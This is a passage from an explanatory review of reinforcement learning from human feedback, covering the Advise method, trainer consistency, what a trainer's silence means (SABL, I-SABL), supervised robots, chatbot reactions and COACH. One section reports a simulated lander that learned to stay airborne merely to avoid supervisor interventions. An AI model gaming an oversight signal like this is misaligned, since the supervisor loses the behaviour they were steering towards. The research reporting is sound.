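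That is odd for a method meant to give each label exactly the right weight. Action biasing also did best with this kind of feedback, so trusting the trainer too much seems to have helped in these small games, perhaps because the agent was still too confident in what it had learned itself. But the researchers warn against overestimating C, especially if labels are rare. At a C of 1, a single mistaken "wrong" rules out the best action until another label corrects it.

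*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) extended Advise to estimate C during training and to accept several trainers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) describes the method. The program first uses its experience and the labels to estimate how likely an action is to be the best. It then uses that estimate to calculate the expected share of correct labels, which becomes the new C. For example, if the program is 90% sure of an action that has three "right" labels and one "wrong", the new C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4, or 0.7. The program repeats both steps with the new C until the estimate settles.

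Yamagata and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates settled near the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed a C of 0.8 for every trainer. A trainer with a C of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to read that trainer's "right" as "wrong".

The program estimates C by comparing the trainer's labels with what the agent has learned from the environment reward. A low C may therefore mean that the coded reward is faulty and the trainer is right to disagree with it. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the system should check both the trainer and the coded reward.

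In Erskine and colleagues' version, the agent also asks for labels on the actions it is least sure about. They tested it on three virtual patients in a diabetes simulator, where the agent chose insulin doses. Blood sugar in the virtual adult stayed within the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions, and 89% with labels on the uncertain ones. In Taxi, a simple driving game with many good routes, labeling the uncertain actions was barely better than labeling random ones. They also found that a fixed C works better than an estimated one if the fixed value is correct.

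How often trainers give feedback seems to matter less than how consistent it is (C). In the simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), more frequent feedback barely improved the results, while more consistent feedback improved them considerably. When consistency was poor, extra feedback slightly worsened them.

### Does the strength of a "wrong" matter?

Advise treats a "wrong" the same way whether Pac-Man wasted a step or walked into the ghost. If the environment reward is good, the agent learns the difference from experience, but it may have to lose a few games first.

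Researchers disagree about whether to ask trainers for more than two labels. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) favors two, arguing that they demand less of the trainer and that errors are easier to correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes numerical ratings as more expressive but often poorly calibrated, and more likely to differ between people. But Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, point out that a strict choice between two robot movements gives no information about how much better one of them is, and they let people show this with a slider.

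In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues measured the drawbacks of asking people for more detailed feedback. They showed 90 online workers 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

People who chose between two labels repeated their earlier judgement 76% of the time. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25% of the time, but came within two points of it 78% of the time. If people picked evenly at random, they would repeat a label 50% of the time and come within two points of an earlier score 40% of the time. Both groups took about the same time, just under half an hour on average.

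Yu and colleagues then trained TAMER agents on the recorded feedback. Agents trained on the raw scores did slightly worse than agents trained on the labels "good" and "bad". For another set of agents, a program first sorted each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and weighted each score by where it fell within its group. These agents earned 4.2 points more on average than agents trained on the two labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. Splitting the scores at the midpoint gave no such gain. So the strength of feedback contains useful information, but a program has to learn how each person uses the scale.

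A compromise is to offer a few grades, as *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does, though it warns that people may grade differently as they tire. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model rated images of a robot opening a drawer more consistently when it used three grades.

Labels treated as evidence can still be graded. A program could use a higher C for an emphatic "wrong" than for a hesitant one. This would work if trainers are emphatic when they are sure, but some may be emphatic because the mistake is serious.

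### Late labels and repeated mistakes

Advise credits each label to the action the agent has just performed. Griffith and colleagues left delayed presses for later work and suggested Knox and Stone's reaction-time method as a starting point. One reviewer thought that Advise might still work, because a late press is another incorrect label. That is plausible if delays vary at random, but if a trainer always presses one action too late, the same wrong actions keep getting the credit.

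The order in which labels arrive also has no effect on the count. Another reviewer asked about trainers who gradually raise their standards, as when someone teaches a rat to pull a chain by first rewarding it for going near the chain. Griffith and colleagues replied that early labels guide exploration, and that once the trainer stops giving labels, what the agent learns from the environment reward takes over. That may take a long time, because old labels never lose weight. With C at 0.8, five early "right" labels multiply an action's weight by 4⁵, or 1,024, and the trainer needs five "wrong" labels to cancel them. In TAMER, one "bad" can be enough to make the agent try something else.

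Repeated mistakes are a more basic problem, because the formula treats every label as independent evidence. Suppose a trainer misunderstands a situation in Pac-Man and labels the same bad move "right" five times. If the only alternative has no labels, the feedback gives the bad move a probability of 99.9%. But all five labels come from one misunderstanding, so they are worth little more than a single label, which would give 80%. Griffith and colleagues state that enough feedback will lead the agent to the best action whenever C is not 0.5, but this doesn't hold if the trainer keeps making the same mistake.

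Dependence between errors also makes C harder to measure. If every label were independently correct with the same probability, the 76% agreement in Yu and colleagues' study would imply a C of about 0.86. But people also agree with themselves when they misjudge a clip the same way twice, so the true C could be lower. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could show where a trainer is unreliable.

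Extending Advise to large tasks may spread such mistakes further. The original version counts labels separately for every state, so neither errors nor correct labels affect similar states. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts from imperfect labels whether an action is truly good. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average, but the network can generalise from a trainer's consistent misunderstanding as well as from correct labels.

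Cederborg and colleagues, who tested Advise with 26 human teachers, acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. They still treated errors as independent, as an approximation, and set C, the assumed probability that feedback is correct, to a cautious 0.7. Experiments with simulated trainers can't show how serious repeated misjudgments are if the simulated errors are random.

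## What does a trainer's silence mean?

Advise learns only from labels, so if the trainer watches an action and doesn't label it, the program's estimate of that action stays the same. But silence can also be informative, as when a dog trainer withholds a treat.

Some reward-based programs count silence as zero, but this still leaves it unclear what the agent should do next, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014). Zero is better than the −1 for a punishment, so perhaps the agent should carry on, but it is worse than the +1 for praise, so perhaps the agent should try something else.

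### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues distinguish four training strategies by how often the trainer responds to correct and to wrong actions. "Usually" in the table means more than half the time.

| Training strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praise | Usually punishment | Little |
| Reward-focused | Usually praise | Usually silence | The action was wrong |
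| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | The action was right |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little |

Silence is implicit feedback when the trainer's strategy makes it informative. The boundaries between the strategies are rough. For example, a trainer who responds to 95% of mistakes but only 55% of correct actions counts as balanced, yet is nine times as likely to stay silent after a correct action as after a mistake.

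### How much can one silence tell the agent?

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues describe a trainer by three probabilities. The trainer first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability e. A trainer who thinks it was right stays silent with probability m+ and otherwise praises it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability m− and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

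after a correct action: (1 − e) × m+ + e × m−

after a wrong action: e × m+ + (1 − e) × m−

A reward-focused trainer might have an m+ of 0.1, an m− of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.05. After a correct action, the probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.14. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

| | Praise | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct action | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
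| After a wrong action | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.86 |

Suppose this trainer is teaching the cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appears at a new point, all four directions are equally likely to be right, and the dog runs up. The trainer does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that up is right falls from 25% to

0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 5%

and each of the other directions rises to about 32%. If the program had assumed the opposite strategy, with an m+ of 0.9 and an m− of 0.1, the two silence probabilities would change places. The same silence would then raise the probability of up from 25% to 67%.

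The trainer's strategy doesn't change what praise or punishment means. In this example, praise is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, and punishment is 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. Silence from the reward-focused trainer is only about six times as likely after a wrong action, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake than punishment is. It would be equally strong only if the trainer praised every action they thought was right and never punished. If m+ and m− are equal, silence is equally likely after correct and wrong actions, so it gives the program no information about whether the action was correct.

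SABL, short for "Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning", applies this calculation after every run. For each point where a rat can appear, it stores the probability that each direction is correct. The dog takes the most probable direction. The program then multiplies each direction's probability by how likely the trainer's response would be if that direction were correct, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

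A reward-based program could also give silence a value that suits the trainer's strategy, but this would not have the same effect. Suppose a trainer is punishment-focused, so the designer sets praise to 1 and silence to 0.5. An action praised once has an average reward of 1. After three more correct runs met with silence, the average falls to 0.63, although each silence should have made the program more certain that the action was right. Loftin and colleagues point out that the program might eventually drop the correct action for this reason.

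### Working out the strategy during training

SABL needs m+ and m− in advance, but designers rarely know how a stranger will teach. I-SABL ("Inferring SABL") estimates the trainer's strategy from the training history. Praise and punishment show which actions are probably right in some situations. The program can then check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations, and use those rates to interpret silence elsewhere.

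The trainer's strategy and the right actions are both unknown, and the program needs each to estimate the other. I-SABL deals with this by expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between the two estimates.

The program starts with a random guess of the policy the trainer wants. Taking this guess as correct, it calculates how well each possible pair of m+ and m− explains the history. All pairs between 0 and 1 start out equally likely. The program then uses the weighted strategies to improve its guess of the policy. In each situation, it gives every action the score

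α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

and picks the action with the highest score. The first part uses the same difference between positive and negative labels as Advise. The number β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent mostly after correct actions and negative if silence mostly follows mistakes. The program repeats both steps until the policy stops changing, and starts again after the dog's next run.

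Suppose that, by the current guess, the dog has made 20 correct runs, 18 of which the trainer praised, and 20 wrong runs, 18 of which the trainer ignored. The values that best fit this history are an m+ of 0.1 and an m− of 0.9. If the program took those values as exact and the error rate as 0.05, α would be about 2.9 and β about −1.8. At a point where the dog has run up twice and the trainer stayed silent both times, up would score −3.6 and the untried directions 0, so the dog would try another direction. A program that ignored silence would still rate all four directions equally.

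I-SABL can't learn a trainer's strategy from silence alone. If the trainer never pressed a key, the history would fit both a trainer who was content with everything and one who disliked everything.

### Which strategies did people use?

Loftin and colleagues ran two online studies with volunteers. They recruited students through a game design class and a computer science mailing list, and dog owners through a Facebook group on reward-based training and a Japanese dog forum. Each volunteer could train several dogs, which all started untrained and used different learning programs, presented in random order. Trainers ended a session when they thought the dog had learned the task or never would.

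About four in ten volunteers dropped out before finishing a session. In the first study, 71 of 126 people finished at least one, and in the second, 26 of 43 did. The results cover only sessions that the trainer formally ended, so they leave out people who gave up in frustration.

Of the volunteers' 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. Silence therefore suggested a mistake in the majority of sessions, which were reward-focused. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, and people with none tended to use a balanced one. The second study showed this less clearly, but only four of its participants had no such experience.

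The researchers also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to do the same task. These workers received $0.25, plus another $0.25 if the agent got at least 90% of the policy right. Of 519 sessions, 446 were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. The bonus gave workers a reason to give as much information as they could, and the researchers had not sought out dog trainers. The researchers excluded sessions in which the agent got less than half of the policy right, which probably removed some of the least active trainers.

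The Mechanical Turk workers trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Loftin and colleagues expected people to avoid punishing a dog, but they found no significant difference between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow. Among people without dog-training experience, though, reward-focused training seemed more common with the dog.

In another version, the dog cried out when punished, and 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 14% for a silent dog at the same bonus. With a larger bonus of $0.75, the shares were 24% for the dog that cried out and 10% for the silent dog. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such details influenced people's strategies, but their tests found no significant differences. The 24% at the smaller bonus represents only six sessions.

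People made few mistakes when they pressed a key. The average error rate was 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% among the Mechanical Turk workers who trained a dog or a robot. One volunteer reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first, and another had trouble with timing. These rates can't include misjudgements that trainers didn't express, because silence doesn't show whether a trainer thought an action was right or wrong.

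### Did the dog learn more from silence?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two programs that treated feedback as numbers and averaged them. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot. SABL learned the right direction for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the TAMER-like program and 19% for the Cobot-like one.

Interpreting silence can't explain this large difference, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and so ignored silence too. Loftin and colleagues attribute the difference to SABL treating feedback as evidence. But SABL also used only the last key press after each run, while the other programs added up all of them. If a trainer pressed "bad" by mistake and then corrected it to "good", SABL recorded praise and the others recorded zero. The study doesn't show how much each of these two features contributed.

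The second study tested whether silence helps by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all twelve directions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two programs took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the directions right, and I-SABL was significantly faster only at getting all twelve right. One would expect this of a program that has to learn the trainer's strategy before it can use silence.

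SABL's success rate was 53% in the first study and 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger share of dog trainers, who often ignored mistakes and so gave SABL less to learn from. About three quarters of the sessions in the second study began with a reward-focused strategy, which favoured I-SABL. Its advantage would probably be smaller among trainers on Mechanical Turk, most of whom used a balanced strategy.

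The researchers then used simulated trainers to test what happens when a program assumes the wrong strategy. An agent moved around a grid of 15 by 15 squares with 48 possible goals and two types of obstacle. The trainer might want it to avoid either type, both or neither, giving 192 possible target policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the program rated the right policy as most likely.

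| Program | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

A program that ignored a reward-focused trainer's silence took more than twice as long to learn, but one that assumed the trainer used the opposite strategy usually failed to learn. In the rat game, for example, if the dog runs the wrong way and the program takes the trainer's silence as approval, the probability of that direction rises to 67%. The dog therefore runs the same way next time, the trainer is silent again, and the probability rises to 93%. A reward-focused trainer sometimes punishes mistakes, but each punishment cancels the effect of fewer than two such silences.

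A balanced trainer is rarely silent, so a wrong assumption about silence does less damage. I-SABL did well with all three trainers and needed only about 15 key presses from the punishment-focused one, because that trainer only corrects mistakes and the agent makes fewer of them as it improves.

These simulations favour both programs, since the simulated trainers followed the same formulas that the programs assumed. Loftin and colleagues also set m+ and m− far apart to make the differences clear. If real trainers had weaker preferences, the program could infer less from their silence, and a wrong assumption would do less harm.

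### Twenty-six people watch Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In their test of Advise, the 26 participants gave no feedback on 30% of actions on average, and the agent did best when it took silence to mean "good".

The participants judged recorded games instead of training an agent live, so everyone judged the same actions and their feedback was easy to compare. The experimenters had played the games, winning some and losing others. Each participant first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised giving feedback on one video. They then watched two five-minute videos on different boards, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time to respond.

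The earlier instructions did not mention silence. The researchers now told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. These participants were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only if they were sure it had made the best move. The other half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so they were to praise reasonable moves and press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that they would look new.

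Each set of feedback then guided a Q-learning agent through 1,000 games. The scores are the agent's average expected reward per game over the whole learning period.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

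Agents learned more from people than from the simulated trainer. The researchers had expected people's feedback to be good, but not as good as the simulated trainer's. The simulated trainer consistently judged moves by one policy that always won, so it marked other moves as bad even if they were part of a different winning route, whereas people accepted any sensible route. Tests that use such a simulated trainer may therefore underestimate how much an agent can learn from people.

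The study's error margins are too narrow because the researchers ran the learning program 30 times on each person's feedback and counted every run as a separate result. But the people's lead over the simulated trainer is large enough to remain even if each person is counted only once.

Telling people that silence means "good" made their feedback less useful. A likely reason is that they stopped praising moves that were merely reasonable, so an agent that learned only from key presses had less praise to use. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because the other group also judged the videos a second time and its scores hardly changed.

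Cederborg and colleagues then tried three ways of handling silence in the feedback from people who had received no instructions about it. Counting silence as "good" gave better results on both boards than counting it as "bad" or ignoring it. Counting it as "good" was also better when people had been told that it would mean "bad".

An agent can benefit from treating silence as approval even if the participants didn't mean it that way. When the researchers trained agents on made-up feedback, approving every action in the videos worked significantly better than condemning every action. A Pac-Man that moves at random almost always dies, whereas the experimenters in the videos played reasonably well, so an agent gains by copying nearly any of their moves. With C at 0.7, counting one silence as "good" gives that action a 0.7 probability of being good, while an action that never appeared in the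 videos stays at 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the experimenters' moves.

The same confusion could arise even if every trainer were reward-focused. Suppose 95% of the moves in a video are good and the trainer has the silence probabilities from the earlier example, 0.14 after a good move and 0.86 after a bad one. A move that meets with silence is then still good with a probability of

0.95 × 0.14 / (0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.86) = 76%

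Silence lowers the probability that the move is right from 95% to 76%. It is therefore evidence against the move, but if the program had to label it "good" or "bad", "good" would still be the better choice. In the rat game, by contrast, about three quarters of the dog's early runs are wrong, so a move that the same trainer meets with silence is unlikely to be right.

The Pac-Man result is therefore compatible with those of Loftin and colleagues. Cederborg and colleagues say that they would need tasks with different mixtures of good and bad actions to find out what people mean by silence. They also suggest that silence may mean different things to different people, and that for some it may mean nothing.

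### Trainers who change their strategy

I-SABL assumes that a trainer keeps the same strategy for the whole session. To test this, Loftin and colleagues classified the first and second halves of each volunteer session separately. In the first study, the strategy stayed the same in 84.7% of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. These trainers may have ignored mistakes while the dog was learning and begun to punish them once it had mostly learned the task.

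This comparison misses changes within each half. It also misses changes that don't cross the 50% line, such as when a trainer responds to 90% of correct actions at first and 60% later.

Two trainers described gradually changing how they gave feedback. One at first rewarded every correct run and ignored mistakes, then rewarded correct runs only at random as the dog improved. The other allowed mistakes at first because the dog was "new", pressed reward up to five times for a success, and later used punishment. For both trainers, silence meant "wrong" early on but later meant little, or even "right".

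Suppose the trainer who switched to random rewards raised m+ from 0.1 to 0.6 and kept m− at 0.9. Silence would go from being six times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one to only about 1.4 times as likely. A program that still used the old values would treat two unrewarded correct runs as stronger evidence than one earlier reward, and the dog might abandon a direction it had learned. I-SABL keeps revising its estimate, but it gives old and new feedback equal weight, so it responds slowly.

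Loftin and colleagues suggest adding changes of strategy to the model, which would require a designer to know why trainers change strategy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) mentions tiredness and the learner's current behavior as possible reasons why trainers give less feedback over time.

### Robots that people can stop

Later researchers have faced the same problem with robots that work under supervision. A person watches the robot, doing nothing most of the time, and takes over the controls when necessary. The person acts much like a punishment-focused trainer, except that taking over also shows the robot what to do.

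*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models when a person will step in. The person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and is likely to take over if their own action seems better by enough to justify the effort. For example, people are more likely to stop a robot arm heading for a glass jar than one heading for a plastic jar. Under this model, silence means that the action the person expected from the robot was good enough, but not necessarily the best.

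The program learns from both the trainer's interventions and the trainer's silence. A robot arm learning to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of training with three attempts each. Competing methods hardly improved. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did and better than always guessing that the person would not step in.

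The model uses only the current moment, but Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people do seem to wait. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. By the researchers' measure, the robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress over the steps before people intervened. Silence after a single bad action is therefore weak evidence about that action, and SABL's assumption that each silence is a response to the latest action would not suit such a task.

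A robot can also learn the wrong lesson if its only goal is to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it only when it descends too fast near the ground. The supervisor stays silent if the lander lands gently, but also if it never goes near the ground. When trained only to avoid interventions, the lander learned to stay in the air.

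Pronovost and colleagues show mathematically that what silence means depends on how strict the supervisor is. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best policy, only that policy earns complete silence. If the supervisor prevents only one dangerous action, many useless policies earn it too. Their solution, which did get the lander to land, is to start with a robot that already has some idea of the task and keep its new policy close to the old one while it learns to avoid interventions.

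### Users who don't click

Chatbot users are silent far more often than people who have agreed to train an agent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that learned from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who could press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" reaction. Each reply counted as 1 if it received the reaction and 0 otherwise.

Silence need not be a problem if every good reply has the same chance of getting a reaction. Suppose satisfied users react 1% of the time and dissatisfied users never do. One user's silence is then almost no evidence of a reply's quality, but over many users, better replies still get more reactions. Replies are ranked wrongly when some kinds of good reply get fewer reactions than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports such a case. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a chatbot's clarifying question and reacted only to the final answer.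 Models trained to predict the thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than useful questions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this by estimating how likely the user is to be satisfied with each reply and how likely the user is to show it. A satisfied user might copy a factual answer into a document but would rarely copy a friendly chat, so the program counts a missing copy as stronger evidence against the factual answer than against the chat. This resembles I-SABL's estimate of m+, except that the probability of silence can differ from one reply to the next.

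Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that counted every missing reaction as a negative. On three data sets, their method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in people's actual preferences, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for the other method. On one data set, the gap between the methods was far larger when users reacted to 10% of the replies they liked than when they reacted to 90%. However, the researchers simulated silence by hiding labels in existing data, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method would work with real users, who have their own reasons for not clicking.

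## Does feedback depend on how the learner already behaves?

Feedback is policy-dependent if it changes with the learner's current behaviour, even for the same action in the same state. For example, a clicker trainer who rewards a dog's first small turn to the right will ignore the same turn later, once the dog can turn halfway round. If people train artificial agents this way, the same feedback means different things at different times. Advise and SABL do not account for this, because they treat every label as evidence about one fixed target. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER also assumes that trainers judge actions against an ideal policy, however the agent currently behaves.

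Several studies, including the one on Cobot, had found that trainers give less feedback over time. The trainers might be responding to the learner's improvement or just getting tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, James MacGlashan, Mark Ho and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by having people judge the same action from learners with different histories.

### One step, three histories

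The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told participants that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

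After every step the dog took, participants moved a slider. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock, through "Do Nothing" in the middle, to praise and treats, and the researchers scored the answers from −50 to 50. Each participant watched three runs from the same starting square. The dog followed a script and ignored all feedback. In the first two runs, one group saw a bad dog, a second saw an alright dog and a third saw a good dog. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, so all participants judged the same first step.

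| Dog's first two runs | Alright route by comparison | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | The same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The three groups differed significantly (p < 0.01, Kruskal–Wallis test). In pairwise comparisons, the group that had seen a bad dog differed from each of the others (p < 0.01), and the other two didn't differ significantly from each other. The evidence that the first group's feedback was positive on average is weaker. A one-sided test gave p < 0.05, but a two-sided test would have missed that threshold.

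Neither the first version of the paper (January 2017) nor the published one gives the number of participants. The results are identical in both, and the averages, spreads and test statistics are consistent with roughly 20 people per group.

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise a step that the others punished, even though the examples had shown them a better route. This doesn't prove that they were thinking about the dog's policy, because people often judge things by contrast with what they have just seen. They might have been just as kind to a second dog after watching a bad one. Either way, a program that learns from one trainer's feedback has the same problem, because the feedback on the same action changes.

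### How much better than usual?

Reinforcement learning already has a measure that compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour. This is the advantage, A:

A = Q − V

V, the value of the state, is the average Q of the available actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses each one. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. A poor learner that almost always takes the worst action has a V of about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 1, or +1. A good learner that almost always takes the best action has a V of about 3, so the same middle action has an advantage of about −1.

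| The learner usually takes | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The middle action | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| The best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

(The Q-values stay the same here because the example assumes that the learner already behaves well in every other state.)

MacGlashan and colleagues show that a trainer whose feedback equals the advantage would follow three habits that behaviour analysts teach to trainers. One is to taper praise as the learner adopts a good action. In the example, praise for the best action falls gradually from +2 to 0. When the learner takes the best action 90% of the time and the worst one otherwise, V is 2.8, so the best action still earns 0.2. Tapering saves the trainer effort, and nobody has to declare the training finished.

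Trainers also scale their feedback to the size of the improvement. They give a learner that is performing poorly +1 for the middle action and +2 for the best one, which highlights the changes that matter most.

The remaining habit is to reward steps towards the goal and later punish the learner if it goes no further, as the column for the middle action shows. This guides the learner even if it would hardly ever find the best action by chance. MacGlashan and colleagues call this habit "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method of the same name.

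The advantage only partly matches the feedback trainers gave in the dog experiment. When a dog that has always taken the alright route takes it again, it is behaving as usual, so its first step has an advantage of 0. If feedback equalled the advantage, trainers would have left the slider near the middle, but they gave an average of −18.3, the harshest of the three groups. They may have judged the dog partly against the best route they knew, or lost patience with a dog that had ignored them for two runs. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

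### COACH: using feedback to change the policy

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage, and the program changes the policy accordingly. MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic with the human trainer. They called their algorithm COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". (The algorithm called COACH in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) is a different one, which learns from corrections.)

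A COACH agent doesn't predict feedback or store the values of actions. It has only a policy, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers written θ (theta). After each action, the program changes them by

α × feedback × (slope of π) / π

where π is the probability that the agent would choose that action in that state. The slope shows how π responds to a small change in each number. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. Dividing by π gives rare actions a larger change each time, which makes up for how seldom they receive feedback. If the feedback is zero, nothing changes.

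Suppose the robot on the nine-square floor can move up or right, and θ contains one preference for each move. Both preferences start at 0, so each move has a probability of 50%. The robot moves up, and the trainer presses "good", worth +1. Under the common softmax rule, the slope divided by π is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the chosen move and −0.5 for the other. With α at 0.5, the preference for moving up rises to 0.25 and the preference for moving right falls to −0.25. The probability of moving up is now 62%, and a second "good" raises it to 71%.

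The convergence argument relies on a 1999 theorem by Richard Sutton and colleagues, which gives the direction in which a small change in θ increases the total expected reward fastest. If feedback equals Q, COACH's changes to θ point in that direction on average. Subtracting V from the feedback doesn't alter the average, because V is the same for every action in a state and the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is.

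The two-move example makes this easy to check. Suppose moving up has a Q of 2 and moving right a Q of 1, so V is 1.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The robot makes each move half the time. Leaving out α, the average change in the preference for moving up is

with Q as feedback: 0.5 × (0.5 × 2) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × 1) = 0.25

with A as feedback: 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × −0.5) = 0.25

With small enough steps, the agent keeps improving until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy might still be better.

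Real trainers can't meet the condition exactly. To calculate the advantage, a trainer would have to look inside the program to see how likely each action is. In practice, trainers estimate this by watching the learner. They would also have to predict how well this particular learner will do after the action, including its mistakes, and then express the answer with a few buttons.

The argument has a gap when trainers give other kinds of feedback. In a later paper, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues point out that COACH has no discount factor, γ. In their example, going left is worth about 4 if future reward is ignored and about 14 if it is counted in full, while going right is worth about 10 either way. Going right is therefore better when γ is below 0.6. But if the trainer's feedback is just the immediate reward,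 COACH goes left whatever the value of γ.

Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each change by γ once for every step since the start of the run. They prove that it converges whether the feedback is the immediate reward, a judgement of whether the action was right, or the advantage. They write in their abstract that the original COACH can go wrong with all three kinds of feedback, but by their analysis it should converge with the advantage. In the example, at least, advantage feedback would cause no trouble, because the trainer would already have discounted the future reward.

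### Three learners, three kinds of feedback

The published version of the 2017 paper adds a simulation in which Q-learning, TAMER and COACH each learned from three kinds of feedback. The agent started in one corner of an eight-by-five grid and had to reach a goal in an adjacent corner, with six forbidden squares in a row between them. MacGlashan and colleagues ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

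| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without an eligibility trace, reasonable with one |
| Judgement of each action: also +1 for every correct move | Did poorly, because it collected praise instead of finishing | Learned well, slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
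| Advantage for the current policy | Struggled; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

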